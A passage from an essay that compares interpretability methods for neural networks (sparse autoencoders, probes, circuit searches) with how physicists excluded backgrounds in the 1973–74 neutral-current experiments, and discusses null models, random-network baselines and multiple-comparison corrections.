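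The proofs also use an approximation for very sparse features. With 1,000 features, each may be active on at most one input in 1,000. Tang and colleagues' artificial benchmark has 1,000 features that are active about ten times as often as this limit allows, so its results do not test the theorems directly. On this benchmark, a TopK SAE recovered 85% of the features by a strict standard, and a penalty-trained SAE recovered none. In a separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, restarting dead latents reduced the final error, as the theory would suggest. Engineers had been doing this since 2023 because it worked, much as the English microscope makers relied on what worked.

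### Assumptions that papers leave out

Even if these theories are incomplete, researchers can state which assumptions their conclusions need. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that researchers seldom do. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for a causal conclusion to follow from the data. Economists routinely state such conditions when they claim that a policy caused an effect, so that others can dispute them.

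Lin and Liu examined ten well-known interpretability papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a good score on a standard measure as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and three more did so with caveats. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and only one person classified them, so these figures are not estimates for the whole field.

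They also had two people classify 30 papers, and again found no section on assumptions in any of them. This adds little, because the two read only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section could hardly appear. The number of papers that substituted a score for an argument was 19 or 26, depending on how the authors resolved disagreements. The more useful part of the paper may be its comparison of what each method usually reports with what that leaves untested:

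| Method | Usual evidence | Untested assumption | Why the evidence is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | The answer changes | The effect travels only by the proposed route, and the circuit includes every route | The effect may use a dormant or parallel route |
| Steering with an SAE latent | Behaviour changes | The dictionary is the network's own, and the latent has no smaller parts | The latent may matter without being a unit |
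| Matching a network to an algorithm | Swapping values has the predicted effect | The search found a real match | The search may have learned a spurious match |
| Probing with ablation | Ablation changes behaviour, or does not | The information is in one place, and ablation removes all of it | If nothing changes, the information may be spread out |

Franklin's strategy of relying on a well-supported theory of the apparatus therefore only partly applies to these tools. It works best for a probe that is used only to show that the activations contain certain information. Ordinary statistics then supplies most of the theory, since a probe that succeeds on suitable new texts must be getting the information from the activations. But if a linear probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that no straight boundary can separate.

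Researchers who study circuits can calculate exactly how changing one activation alters later ones, because they know the operations the network performs. But they have no comparable theory of which components or directions to treat as the parts of a circuit, and a circuit built from dictionary latents relies on the assumptions behind the dictionary.

SAEs have the weakest theoretical support of these tools, because the linear representation hypothesis has known exceptions and would not guarantee the right dictionary even if it always held. Hindupur and colleagues' results resemble Abbe's because both let researchers predict what an instrument will miss from how it is built. But Abbe's limit depends on the wavelength and the lens, which a microscopist can measure before looking at the specimen. To predict what an SAE will miss in a particular network, a researcher would have to know how concepts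 are arranged in that network, which is usually what she is using the SAE to find out.

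## How did physicists decide that a background was excluded and an experiment could end?

Microscopists could use Abbe's theory to work out what they would miss, but experimenters also need to know what else could have produced what they do see. They can often find out without a full theory of the apparatus. A background is an event or signal that looks like the effect sought but has another cause. In *How Experiments End*, Galison argued that removing backgrounds is the central work of an experiment. Since a physicist can always think of another possible background, he also asked when she may stop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he answered that an experiment ends when the experimenters believe their result will stand up in court. His most detailed example is the discovery of weak neutral currents in 1973 and 1974.

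### An event with no muon

Neutrinos have no electric charge and very rarely interact with matter. When one hits an atomic nucleus, it may turn into a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, and produce hadrons, which are particles such as protons and pions. Physicists call this a charged-current event. In a neutral-current event, the neutrino would also produce hadrons but would remain a neutrino.

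In the 1960s most physicists thought neutral currents did not exist. Experiments on the decay of particles called kaons had found none, even though some could have detected decays as rare as one in a million, and few physicists saw a reason to expect neutral currents in neutrino experiments. This changed in 1971, when Gerard 't Hooft showed that a theory by Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam, which predicted neutral currents, was mathematically sound.

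Gargamelle, a bubble chamber at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, was a tank about five metres long filled with liquid freon. Charged particles left lines of bubbles, which cameras photographed, while neutral particles left no track. A charged-current event looked like a cluster of hadron tracks plus the long, smooth track of a muon leaving the chamber. A neutral-current event would look like a cluster of hadron tracks that began in the middle of the liquid, with no track leading in and no muon track leading out.

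A neutron can produce the same picture as a neutral-current event. It has no charge, so it leaves no track as it enters, and when it hits a nucleus it produces hadrons and no muon. The neutrino beam created neutrons by striking the magnet and shielding around the chamber. Haidt writes in *The discovery of weak neutral currents* that the group had been collecting such photographs from the start to find out how many neutrons were contaminating its charged-current events. When theorists asked the group to look for neutral currents, the candidates were already among the events it had attributed to neutrons.

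The group also worried about backgrounds other than neutrons. Galison reports in *How the first neutral-current experiments ended* that its 1972 list of five backgrounds included cosmic rays, neutral kaons and slow muons that stopped in the liquid and so looked like hadrons. Physicists projected enlarged photographs and argued over them one by one, and their records contain verdicts such as "OUT possible μ". They kept only events whose hadrons had more than 1 GeV of energy, since neutrons tended to produce lower-energy ones. They also selected charged-current events by their hadrons alone, ignoring the muon, so that they could compare them fairly with neutral-current events.

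### Counting the neutrons

The first argument against neutrons used the positions of the events. A neutron travels about 70 centimetres on average in the liquid before it hits something. If neutrons came in through the front of the chamber, only about 5% would get past 2.1 metres, so neutron events should cluster near the front. Neutrinos almost never interact, so neutrino events should be equally common along the whole chamber. By March 1973 the group had around a hundred candidates, which were distributed much like the charged-current events.

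Two members of the group, Jack Fry and Dieter Haidt, objected that the even spread did not rule out neutrons. The neutrino beam was wider than the chamber, so it also struck the magnet coils around it, and neutrons from the coils would enter the chamber from the side all along its length. An energetic neutron can also knock out further neutrons or protons, which do the same in turn, and such a cascade reaches much further than 70 centimetres. The group therefore had to calculate how many neutrons there were.

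Some neutrons could be identified because the photograph also showed the collision that produced them. In these associated events, a neutrino struck a nucleus inside the chamber, producing a muon and a neutron, and the neutron then made its own cluster of tracks. Neutrons from outside came from the same kind of collision, so physicists could use the number of associated events to estimate how many outside neutrons to expect.

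*Neutral currents* (CERN Courier, 2003), a memoir by the Gargamelle physicist Donald Perkins, gives a simple version of the calculation. It is easiest to follow with distances measured in units of the interaction length, the average distance a neutron travels before a collision.

1. Neutrinos produce neutrons at a steady rate per interaction length, inside the chamber and outside it.
2. Because of cascades, energetic neutrons could reach the chamber from about 2.2 interaction lengths back in the shielding. The number of unseen neutrons entering is therefore proportional to 2.2.
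3. The usable part of the chamber was about 4.4 interaction lengths long. A neutron produced inside needs about one of these to hit something, so the number of associated events is proportional to 4.4 − 1, or 3.4.
4. There should be about 2.2 / 3.4, or 0.65, neutron events from outside for every associated event. (Perkins gives 0.7.)

This version assumes that everything travels along the beam. The full computer simulation included neutrons from the side and followed the cascades through the coils and shielding. It gave 0.7 ± 0.3. The group then supposed, for the sake of argument, that every candidate was a neutron:

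| | Neutrino beam | Antineutrino beam |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral-current candidates | 102 | 64 |
| Associated events | 15 | 12 |
| Candidates per associated event | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| Ratio predicted for neutrons | 0.7 ± 0.3 | 0.7 ± 0.3 |
| Neutrons expected among the candidates | about 10 | about 8 |

Neutrons could explain all 102 candidates in the neutrino beam only if the predicted ratio were almost ten times too small. Fifteen associated events is a small sample, but even if the expected number were thirty, neutrons would account for only about 21 of the candidates. The argument's weak point was the simulation of the cascades, on which the predicted ratio depended.

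Different members of the group found different evidence convincing. Some relied on the positions of the events and others on the simulation. Many liked a simpler argument that treated the neutrons as in equilibrium with the neutrino beam, and several gave great weight to a single photograph of an electron that a neutrino had apparently struck. News that a rival group at Fermilab, near Chicago, was close behind also influenced the decision to publish in July 1973. Donald Cundy, one of the Gargamelle physicists, did not think the paper was convincing enough yet.

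Many outsiders agreed with him, and some said that Gargamelle had merely rediscovered the neutron. In November and December 1973 the group answered by firing protons of four known energies into the chamber. Because protons leave tracks, the physicists could observe the cascades they had previously had to simulate. They predicted the lengths of the cascades in advance, and the measurements agreed. The test calibrated the part of the argument that critics most doubted, and it could have shown that the group was wrong.

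### The Fermilab experiment

The Fermilab detector had two stages. Hadrons deposited their energy in the first. The second lay behind thick iron, which stops most hadrons but lets muons through, so anything that reached it was probably a muon. The electronics were originally designed to record an event only if a muon reached the second stage. Neutral-current events produce no muon, so the experiment could have run for years without recording one, and their absence from the data would not have been evidence against neutral currents. In 1972, after Weinberg had pressed Carlo Rubbia, one of the experiment's leaders, to look for neutral currents, the group added a trigger that responded to hadron energy alone.

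Events without muons soon appeared. Alfred Mann, another leader, recalled that neutral currents were "the last conclusion we came to". The group suspected that muons were leaving the first stage at wide angles and missing the second, and wrote computer simulations to estimate how often this happened.

Mayo (1994), in *The New Experimentalism, Topical Hypotheses, and Learning from Error*, uses one set of the group's figures to illustrate her argument from error. There were 56 events with a muon and 54 without, and escaping muons should have produced about 24 of the 54. The ratio of muonless to muon events was 54/56 instead of the expected 24/56. The difference of 0.54 was 5.1 times the standard deviation of about 0.105. Escaping muons would almost never produce so many muonless events by chance, and Mayo concludes that the experiment was a very reliable test of whether they could explain the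 result.

Mayo's conclusion depends on the simulation's figure of 24. If the true figure were 40, the same formula would give an excess of only 1.7 standard deviations. She recognises that her statistical argument relies on such information, which the physicists obtained through separate work on how muons escape. The calculation also tests only one rival explanation. The journal's referees had doubts about both the muons and the statistics, and recommended against publication until the group had addressed these doubts.

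Meanwhile, the group rebuilt the detector to catch more of the wide-angle muons. They moved the first muon counter closer, which left room for only 13 inches of steel in front of it instead of four feet. Fewer muons escaped, but hadrons now passed through the thinner steel, and the group counted them as muons. They therefore misclassified real neutral-current events as charged-current events.

The group knew about punch-through but underestimated it by more than a factor of two. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that 100 events have no detectable muon, 60 because a muon escaped and 40 because of neutral currents. If hadrons punch through in 30 of the 100, the physicists count only 70 as muonless. If they think that hadrons punch through in only 13% of such events, they correct the 70 to about 80, subtract the 60 with escaped muons, and are left with about 20 neutral-current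 events instead of 40.

By mid-November 1973 the leaders believed the effect had disappeared. They drafted a paper that put the ratio of neutral-current to charged-current events at 0.05 ± 0.05, and Rubbia took an unsigned letter with a similar result to CERN. The director of CERN called in the Gargamelle group for cross-examination. The group stood by its result, but one senior CERN physicist bet against it and eventually lost half his wine cellar, according to CERN Courier.

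David Cline, the third leader of the Fermilab group, had spent much of his career showing that neutral currents were absent from kaon decays, and had expected to show the same in this experiment. In December he wrote to his colleagues, "At present I don't see how to make these effects go away." He gave three reasons. The simulation now left a signal of about 10%, the events were distributed through the detector as neutrino events should be, and 5 of the 20 best candidates had no hint of a muon at a wide angle. Cline had tried and failed to explain the effects by a known process, but by writing "at present" he allowed that someone else might succeed.

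A few days later, three members of the group finished a detailed study of punch-through, and the signal rose to between 12% and 15%. The group published in April 1974. By then other physicists were joking that the group had discovered "alternating" neutral currents. Several other experiments confirmed neutral currents that year.

### When theory says stop

Experimenters can also stop looking for errors because they like the answer. In 1915 Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured how much an iron bar turns when magnetised, in order to find the gyromagnetic ratio, g, which relates an electron's magnetism to its rotation. Their theory, in which orbiting electrons cause magnetism, predicted a g of 1. When their measurements gave 1, they stopped looking for errors. Later experiments gave a value close to 2.

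Physicists naturally tend to stop looking for errors when their result agrees with a theory or with earlier measurements. *Review of How Experiments End* (Franklin, 1988) mentions a quantity in kaon decay whose average measured value before 1973 differed from the later average by eight standard deviations. Chance would hardly ever produce such a difference, so some of the experimenters must have missed errors. In Einstein and de Haas's case, repetition corrected the error. The measurement mattered enough for many others to try it, and they eventually agreed on a value that contradicted the theory.

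Theory can also change which events count as background. In the 1930s, physicists studying cosmic rays saw some particles produce showers of other particles in matter, while others went straight through. They thought they understood the penetrating particles and found the showers puzzling. Then J. F. Carlson and J. Robert Oppenheimer calculated that ordinary electrons should produce showers. This explained the showers but left the penetrating particles unexplained, and these turned out to be muons. A list of backgrounds is therefore only as reliable as the theory used to predict what each known process looks like.

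### Were neutral currents merely useful?

Pickering treated neutral currents much as he treated Morpurgo's quark search. He argued that physicists had changed how they interpreted neutral-current events, and that they accepted neutral currents because this gave theorists and experimenters more fruitful work. On this view, the discovery could be undone if physicists changed how they interpreted the events again.

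Some of the history supports him. In 1963 a CERN experiment reported that one type of neutral-current event was at most 3% as common as its charged-current counterpart. The accepted figure is about 12%. A graduate student found that the limit came from a bookkeeping error, but the group did not publish a correction until 1970, partly because few people seemed interested. Physicists looked again only when a promising theory gave them a reason to, and the same theory led the Fermilab group to change a trigger that had excluded the effect.

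But usefulness does not explain what happened at Fermilab in the autumn of 1973. The new theory was already attractive and the Fermilab group had announced evidence for neutral currents, yet its leaders drafted a paper denying them. Cline then gave up that conclusion, although it suited his earlier work and would have refuted a competitor. According to Perkins, the final Fermilab values were also inconsistent with the theory for any value of its one free parameter. As Franklin summarises it, Galison replies that physicists can use a theory to decide what to look for and which events to select, but the theory cannot guarantee that the events will be there.

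Pickering's *Review of How Experiments End* (1988) complained that Galison treats the last argument in a controversy as unarguable and the earlier ones with irony. This is a fair warning about hindsight, since the November result also had arguments behind it. Still, physicists could see what was wrong with those arguments, and that the rebuilt detector was unreliable, without first deciding whether neutral currents existed. This is a way out of Collins's circle. It was possible because punch-through depends on how hadrons travel through steel, and one member of the group estimated it from earlier measurements of pions.

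The sociologist David Bloor (1991), in *Review of How Experiments End*, made a different objection. A court is a social institution, so he could not see how Galison's phrase "standing up in court" improved on sociologists' existing accounts of negotiation and consensus. He also denied that sociologists leave nature out. Bloor is right that the phrase describes how scientists persuade one another and does not by itself explain why they should be persuaded. Franklin, too, wanted a fuller account of why removing backgrounds gives good reason for belief. That explanation has to come from the details of the experiments, such as the fact that critics could make the Gargamelle group defend its treatment of cascades but had no control over how far the protons would travel.

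### The test

The Gargamelle argument can serve as a general test. The experimenter lists everything else that could produce events like the ones she has found, measures or calculates how many each would produce, and shows that the total falls short of the number observed. She should use pessimistic estimates. In the Gargamelle case, neutrons accounted for only 15 of the 102 candidates in the neutrino beam, even at the upper end of the simulation's uncertainty.

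The Fermilab experiment showed that the list has to include ways of losing real events as well as ways of gaining false ones, since punch-through hid the effect instead of imitating it. Physicists also have to make a new list whenever they change the apparatus, because a change can reduce one error but increase another, as the thinner steel did.

A researcher could apply the test Galison described in physics to a neural network. Suppose she patches 500 components of a language model from a sentence about Italy into one about France, and 40 of the patches change the answer. Some may do so only because any disturbance would, so she patches in values from unrelated sentences about France, and 12 components change the answer. Others may respond to sentence length, so she patches between long and short sentences about France, and 9 components change the answer. These two effects account for at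 most 21 of the 40. Running the same procedure on a null model, a network built to contain nothing of interest, could reveal sources of background she had not thought of.

A shortfall of 19 would be evidence that some components carry information about the country, provided the two checks disturb the network about as much as the original patches did, but she could not tell from it which components do. The Gargamelle group could not identify which of its 102 candidates were neutrons either, but it didn't need to because it was claiming only that neutral currents exist. An interpretability researcher who wants to say what a particular component does has to exclude the rival explanations for that component.

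## What do these tools report when there is nothing to find?

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis of the scans. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a complete analysis returns an explanation of a system that contains nothing relevant.

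The salmon served as a null model. A researcher can make one from a neural network by keeping its architecture and replacing its learned parameters with random numbers. The network then loses every ability it learned, so anything a tool still finds in it cannot come from what it learned.

The Gargamelle physicists knew that their main background was neutrons, and each tool for reading networks has its own background. A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may learn to do the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. An SAE's dictionary may reflect patterns in the text, which pass through a network whether or not it has learned anything. A circuit search keeps whichever parts of the network score best, so it always returns some circuit.

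### What a probe can learn by itself

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured the first of these backgrounds for probes that read a word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A probe that does this well may have found grammatical information, or it may only have recognised each word and memorised its usual tag.

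To find out how much a probe can memorise, they invented the control task. For each word in the vocabulary they drew one of 45 tags at random, and gave the word that tag wherever it appeared. "River" might be a verb in every sentence. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
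|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was the most accurate, but it learned the random tags nearly as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

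Random tags imitate language poorly. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas in a control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal probe for the control task only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the activations came from a random network. A low score on the control task may therefore mean that the activations make words hard to identify, rather than that the probe memorises poorly. Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one of the same kind, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, presents selectivity as a baseline for probes.

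### Real labels, random network

A control task randomises the labels and leaves the network alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does the reverse. Its authors trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, an older language model from Google, and then did the same with 100 copies of BERT that had random parameters. If b of B random copies do at least as well as the real network, the p-value is

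p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

With 100 random copies, the p-value is about 0.01 if none does as well as the real model and 0.08 if seven do. Probes on every layer of the real BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, although the later layers were starting to do better than the copies.

A probe can work well on a random network because the input words already carry information about sentiment. The network's layers scramble the numbers that stand for "awful", but they do so similarly each time, so a probe can learn that the scrambled pattern goes with bad reviews.

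The same test gave a more favourable result for geography. The researchers kept the embeddings of Pythia 160M (the lists of numbers it has learned for each word or word fragment) and randomised the layers above them. A linear probe for latitude and longitude explained about 45% of the variation in places' positions from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after the random layers. After the trained layers, the probe did slightly better than on the embeddings alone, and by the end of the network it did clearly better than after the random layers. This null model measures only what the layers add, because the embeddings were also trained.

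Whether a probe's success on a random network counts as an artifact depends on what the researcher claims. If she claims only that the activations contain information about sentiment, she is right about both BERT and its random copies. If she claims that BERT has learned to work out sentiment, her evidence is how much better the probe does on BERT than on the random copies.

### Dictionaries for a random network

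Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried the same null model on SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random parameters. For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote a label, then used it to judge whether highlighted words in a text activated the latent. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped on the largest model, but on the smallest, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

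Heap and colleagues ran a further control that helps to explain the high scores. In the trained model, they replaced each word's embedding with fresh noise every time the word appeared, so the network could no longer tell that two occurrences were the same word. The scores dropped almost to chance. The labels for the random networks' latents therefore accurately described the text rather than the networks.

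Some algebra shows how the text's structure can survive a random network. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few active properties out of many possible ones:

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

If the layer multiplies x by a matrix W, whose entries may be random, the result is

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + … + zₘ(Wdₘ)

The directions have changed but the strengths z have not, so an SAE trained on the output may find latents that respond to the same properties as before. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks preserve this kind of structure and may even add to it. They leave open which effect explains the results on Pythia.

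The trained and random networks did differ in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words, which Heap and colleagues measured using entropy. A latent that responds to a single word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. It was lower in the random models, because most latents responded to one word or a few. Entropy alone does not measure abstractness, since the version with noisy embeddings also had high entropy even though its latents had no accurate labels.

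### Dictionaries that barely learn

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE. They first checked whether SAEs could recover features they had planted in artificial data. Each data point was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding about 20 of 3,200 known directions. They gave four SAE designs the right dictionary size and average number of active latents.

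In the more realistic version, some directions were much more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the data, but three of them (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while the other three recovered almost none. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 directions but still explained about two thirds of the variance.

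As in Tang and colleagues' example with two activations, an SAE can reconstruct data well with the wrong directions, and a large dictionary makes this easier. For example, if 36 arrows are spaced evenly around a compass, any other arrow points within 5 degrees of one of them. That compass arrow, stretched to the right length, accounts for at least 99% of the other arrow's squared length, whatever directions the data came from. An SAE's 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space are much further apart than this, but it can combine about 20 of them.

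Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its fixed number of latents per input leaves less room for alternative solutions. But someone has to choose that number, and nobody knows the right one for a real network. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another experiment on artificial data in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when it kept 50 latents instead of 20. On real activations, SAEs with random parts came close to TopK too, so its success on artificial data may not carry over.

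For the tests on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used three baselines. One had random decoder directions that never changed. Another had a random encoder, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each latent. In the third, the decoder directions started at random and could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with where they started. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B:

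| Measure | Trained SAE | Random decoder | Random encoder | Nearly fixed decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

Sparse probing picks the one latent that best separates texts with some property from texts without it, and measures how accurately that latent separates them. Guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without also changing which language it says people speak there. A fourth measure was how well a language model could label the latents. The nearly fixed decoder scored 0.88 on this measure, and the trained SAE scored 0.90.

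Korznikov and colleagues report that their baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, against 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for trained SAEs. But the baseline scores come from different baselines. The random decoder that scored 0.69 on probing scored only 0.55 on editing, and the nearly fixed decoder that scored 0.73 on editing scored only 0.66 on probing. Across two language models, trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20.

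The nearly fixed decoder is also less random than it sounds. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The decoder's editing score therefore shows that a latent can pass without closely matching a feature, which is a weaker result than a random dictionary passing. Under a stricter limit of 0.95, the similarity to such a feature could be at most about 0.31, yet the scores fell only to 0.68 on editing and 0.64 on probing.

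The editing test is also flawed, because a tool that changes nothing should score about 0.5. The score averages whether the intended attribute changes and whether the others stay the same, and such a tool fails the first part and passes the second. On Llama 3 8B, one baseline explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, while the trained SAE scored 0.527. We can learn very little about either dictionary from such a small gap.

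### Are the latents at fault, or the measures?

Both groups present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as proof that SAEs find nothing. This is reasonable, because SAEs trained on two networks can get the same score on a test and still differ in ways the test doesn't measure. Trained models' latents do seem to be more abstract in later layers, and Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess models in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that chess differs from language because a useful concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not correspond to a rare pattern in the input. Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison of seeds also distinguished trained networks from random ones, since most latents from their random version of GPT-2 did not reappear across seeds.

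But accepting this defence means that a well-scoring label is no longer a reason to believe a latent corresponds to a feature, even if it does. That belief needs support from a measure on which the null model does badly, and few of the usual measures have passed that test.

### Thirty-four million chances

Sparse probing uses the best latent out of tens of thousands, and with that many candidates some will fit a property by chance. The calculation that troubled physicists looking for bumps applies here too. Suppose a researcher has a dictionary of 34 million latents and looks for any whose activity differs between honest and dishonest texts by at least four standard deviations. If none of them has anything to do with honesty, the number that pass by chance will be about

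34,000,000 × 0.000064 ≈ 2,200

About half of these would be more active on dishonest texts, and she could report them all as latents for dishonesty. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, she would need the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by 34 million and gives a threshold of just over six standard deviations. This correction removes the false result from the salmon scan, but it also removes real effects that are too weak to reach the threshold.

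She could instead accept some false alarms and limit their share of what she reports. The expected share is the false discovery rate. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls it with knockoffs, which are artificial latents that act as decoys:

1. For each latent, make a knockoff that has the same correlations with the other latents, without using the labels. It can then add nothing about the labels beyond what the real latents already provide.
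2. Fit one classifier that predicts the labels from the real latents and the knockoffs together.
3. For each pair, subtract the size of the knockoff's weight from the size of the real latent's weight to get a score W.
4. Choose the lowest threshold t for which the number of latents with W at or below −t, plus one, is at most 10% of the number with W at or above t.

The method works because a useless latent is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of latents that score well below their knockoffs is therefore a rough estimate of how many useless ones score above theirs by the same margin.

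Enkhbayar applied this to sentiment in film reviews, using the 512 most active of the 32,768 latents in an SAE for Pythia 70M. The procedure selected 129. By the rule in step 4, at most 11 latents can have lost to their knockoffs by the same margin, since (1 + 11)/129 is about 0.09. On average, no more than about a tenth of the latents selected this way should be false discoveries.

This guarantee depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the latents. Enkhbayar drew them from a bell-shaped distribution, but latents are never negative and many are usually zero. Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the latents carry no relevant signal. This does not follow, because a latent can also fail when its signal is weak or when another latent carries the same information.

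Knockoffs also control only for chance. If an SAE trained on a random network had a latent for "awful", that latent could easily outperform its knockoff, because the word does predict bad reviews. To rule out this background signal from the text, a researcher would also have to repeat the analysis on a random network.

### Circuits and random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised statistical tests for circuits and applied them to six circuits that other researchers had described. Three of the tests check for properties that an ideal circuit would have. First, the circuit should do the task as well as the whole network, so each should beat the other on about half the examples. Second, the network that remains after removing the circuit should perform in a way unrelated to the original network's performance. Third,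 every connection in the circuit should matter more than a connection from a random path added to it.

Two circuits from compiled Tracr networks passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the second and third, and one for completing Python documentation passed only the third. The GPT-2 circuit for the task with Mary and John failed all three, as did one for choosing a year later than a given year. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections from that last circuit without making it less faithful. Passing either of the first two tests means only that the researchers found no significant departure from the ideal, and they did not measure how often the tests would miss one.

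They also compared the four circuits from trained networks with random ones, made by joining random paths from the network's input to its output. With 100 random circuits, a circuit had to be more faithful than at least 96 of them to pass, which is the number needed to show with statistical significance that it beats more than 90% of random circuits. All four did much better than random circuits of the same size. The Mary and John circuit also beat random circuits that contained 90% of the network's connections. It is therefore far from a random selection of parts, although it is not the complete and minimal mechanism that the word "circuit" suggests.

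The damage from removing a circuit was a less reliable measure. With one kind of patching, removing every connection in GPT-2 hurt its performance on the Mary and John task less than removing the circuit alone. Shi and colleagues concluded that this measure can reflect artifacts of the test data.

More recent work also compares circuits with random ones. *MechRL* (2026) checks that a circuit stops working when a random one of the same size replaces it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) repeated a circuit search on one model and one task, using different defensible settings. The circuits it found varied less than random circuits of the same size (instability of 0.27 versus 0.42).

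A random circuit is a lenient null model for a circuit found by search, because the random one wasn't selected from many candidates. Suppose a task has yes-or-no answers and a useless circuit agrees with the network half the time. The chance that it agrees on at least nine of ten prompts is about 1%, so a search through 1,000 useless circuits should find about eleven that do. On ten new prompts, each of those eleven would agree with the network about five times. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) warns about this kind of search, in which researchers scan many candidates and refine their hypotheses as they go, and proposes statistics that remain valid when they do.

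Testing a circuit on new prompts shows whether it fitted the old ones by luck, but a search might find a circuit that works reliably even in a network with no mechanism worth describing. To test for that, a researcher has to run the whole search on a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025), who searched small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, including in networks with random parameters.

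## Is one clear example better evidence than many weak ones?

Some members of the Gargamelle group found the single photograph of a struck electron more convincing than the hundred or so events that were too numerous for neutrons to have caused them all. Galison thought such preferences depended largely on which instruments a physicist had learned to use. In the opening chapter of *Image and Logic* (1997), he sorts twentieth-century particle detectors into two traditions, each with its own idea of proof.

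### Pictures and counts

Physicists in the image tradition built devices that make pictures. A charged particle leaves a trail of droplets in a cloud chamber, a line in the thick photographic layer of a nuclear emulsion, and a string of bubbles in a bubble chamber such as Gargamelle. These physicists hoped for a golden event, "the single picture of such clarity and distinctness that it commands acceptance". One example is Carl Anderson's 1932 photograph of a positron, the electron's positively charged counterpart.

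The logic tradition built counters, such as Geiger counters, and wired them to circuits that picked out particular combinations of clicks. In the 1930s, experimenters put one counter above a bar of gold and another below it to test whether cosmic-ray particles could get through. Different particles sometimes hit the two counters at the same time by chance, so a single joint click couldn't show that a particle had gone through the gold. But if the experimenters expected 100 joint clicks by chance in a night and recorded 160, the excess would be six standard deviations. Some particles would almost certainly have gone through the gold, although nobody could say which of the 160 clicks they caused.

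Image physicists thought counters left out most of what happened, and that the circuits discarded events before anyone could look at them. This was a real danger, since the original trigger at Fermilab ignored every event without a muon. Logic physicists distrusted conclusions drawn from a handful of pictures. By the 1960s they could point to many striking photographs that nobody had repeated, and one of them said of a picture he had taken that anything can happen once. They also wanted results while the experiment was running, so they could change the apparatus and see whether the effect survived.

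Galison explains the difference using a distinction from the philosopher Hartry Field. A detector can be reliable in the sense that it records whatever happens, or in the sense that whatever it records really happened. A smoke alarm that never misses a fire but also goes off for burnt toast is reliable only in the first sense. Physicists in the image tradition gave priority to the first kind of reliability, and those in the logic tradition to the second.

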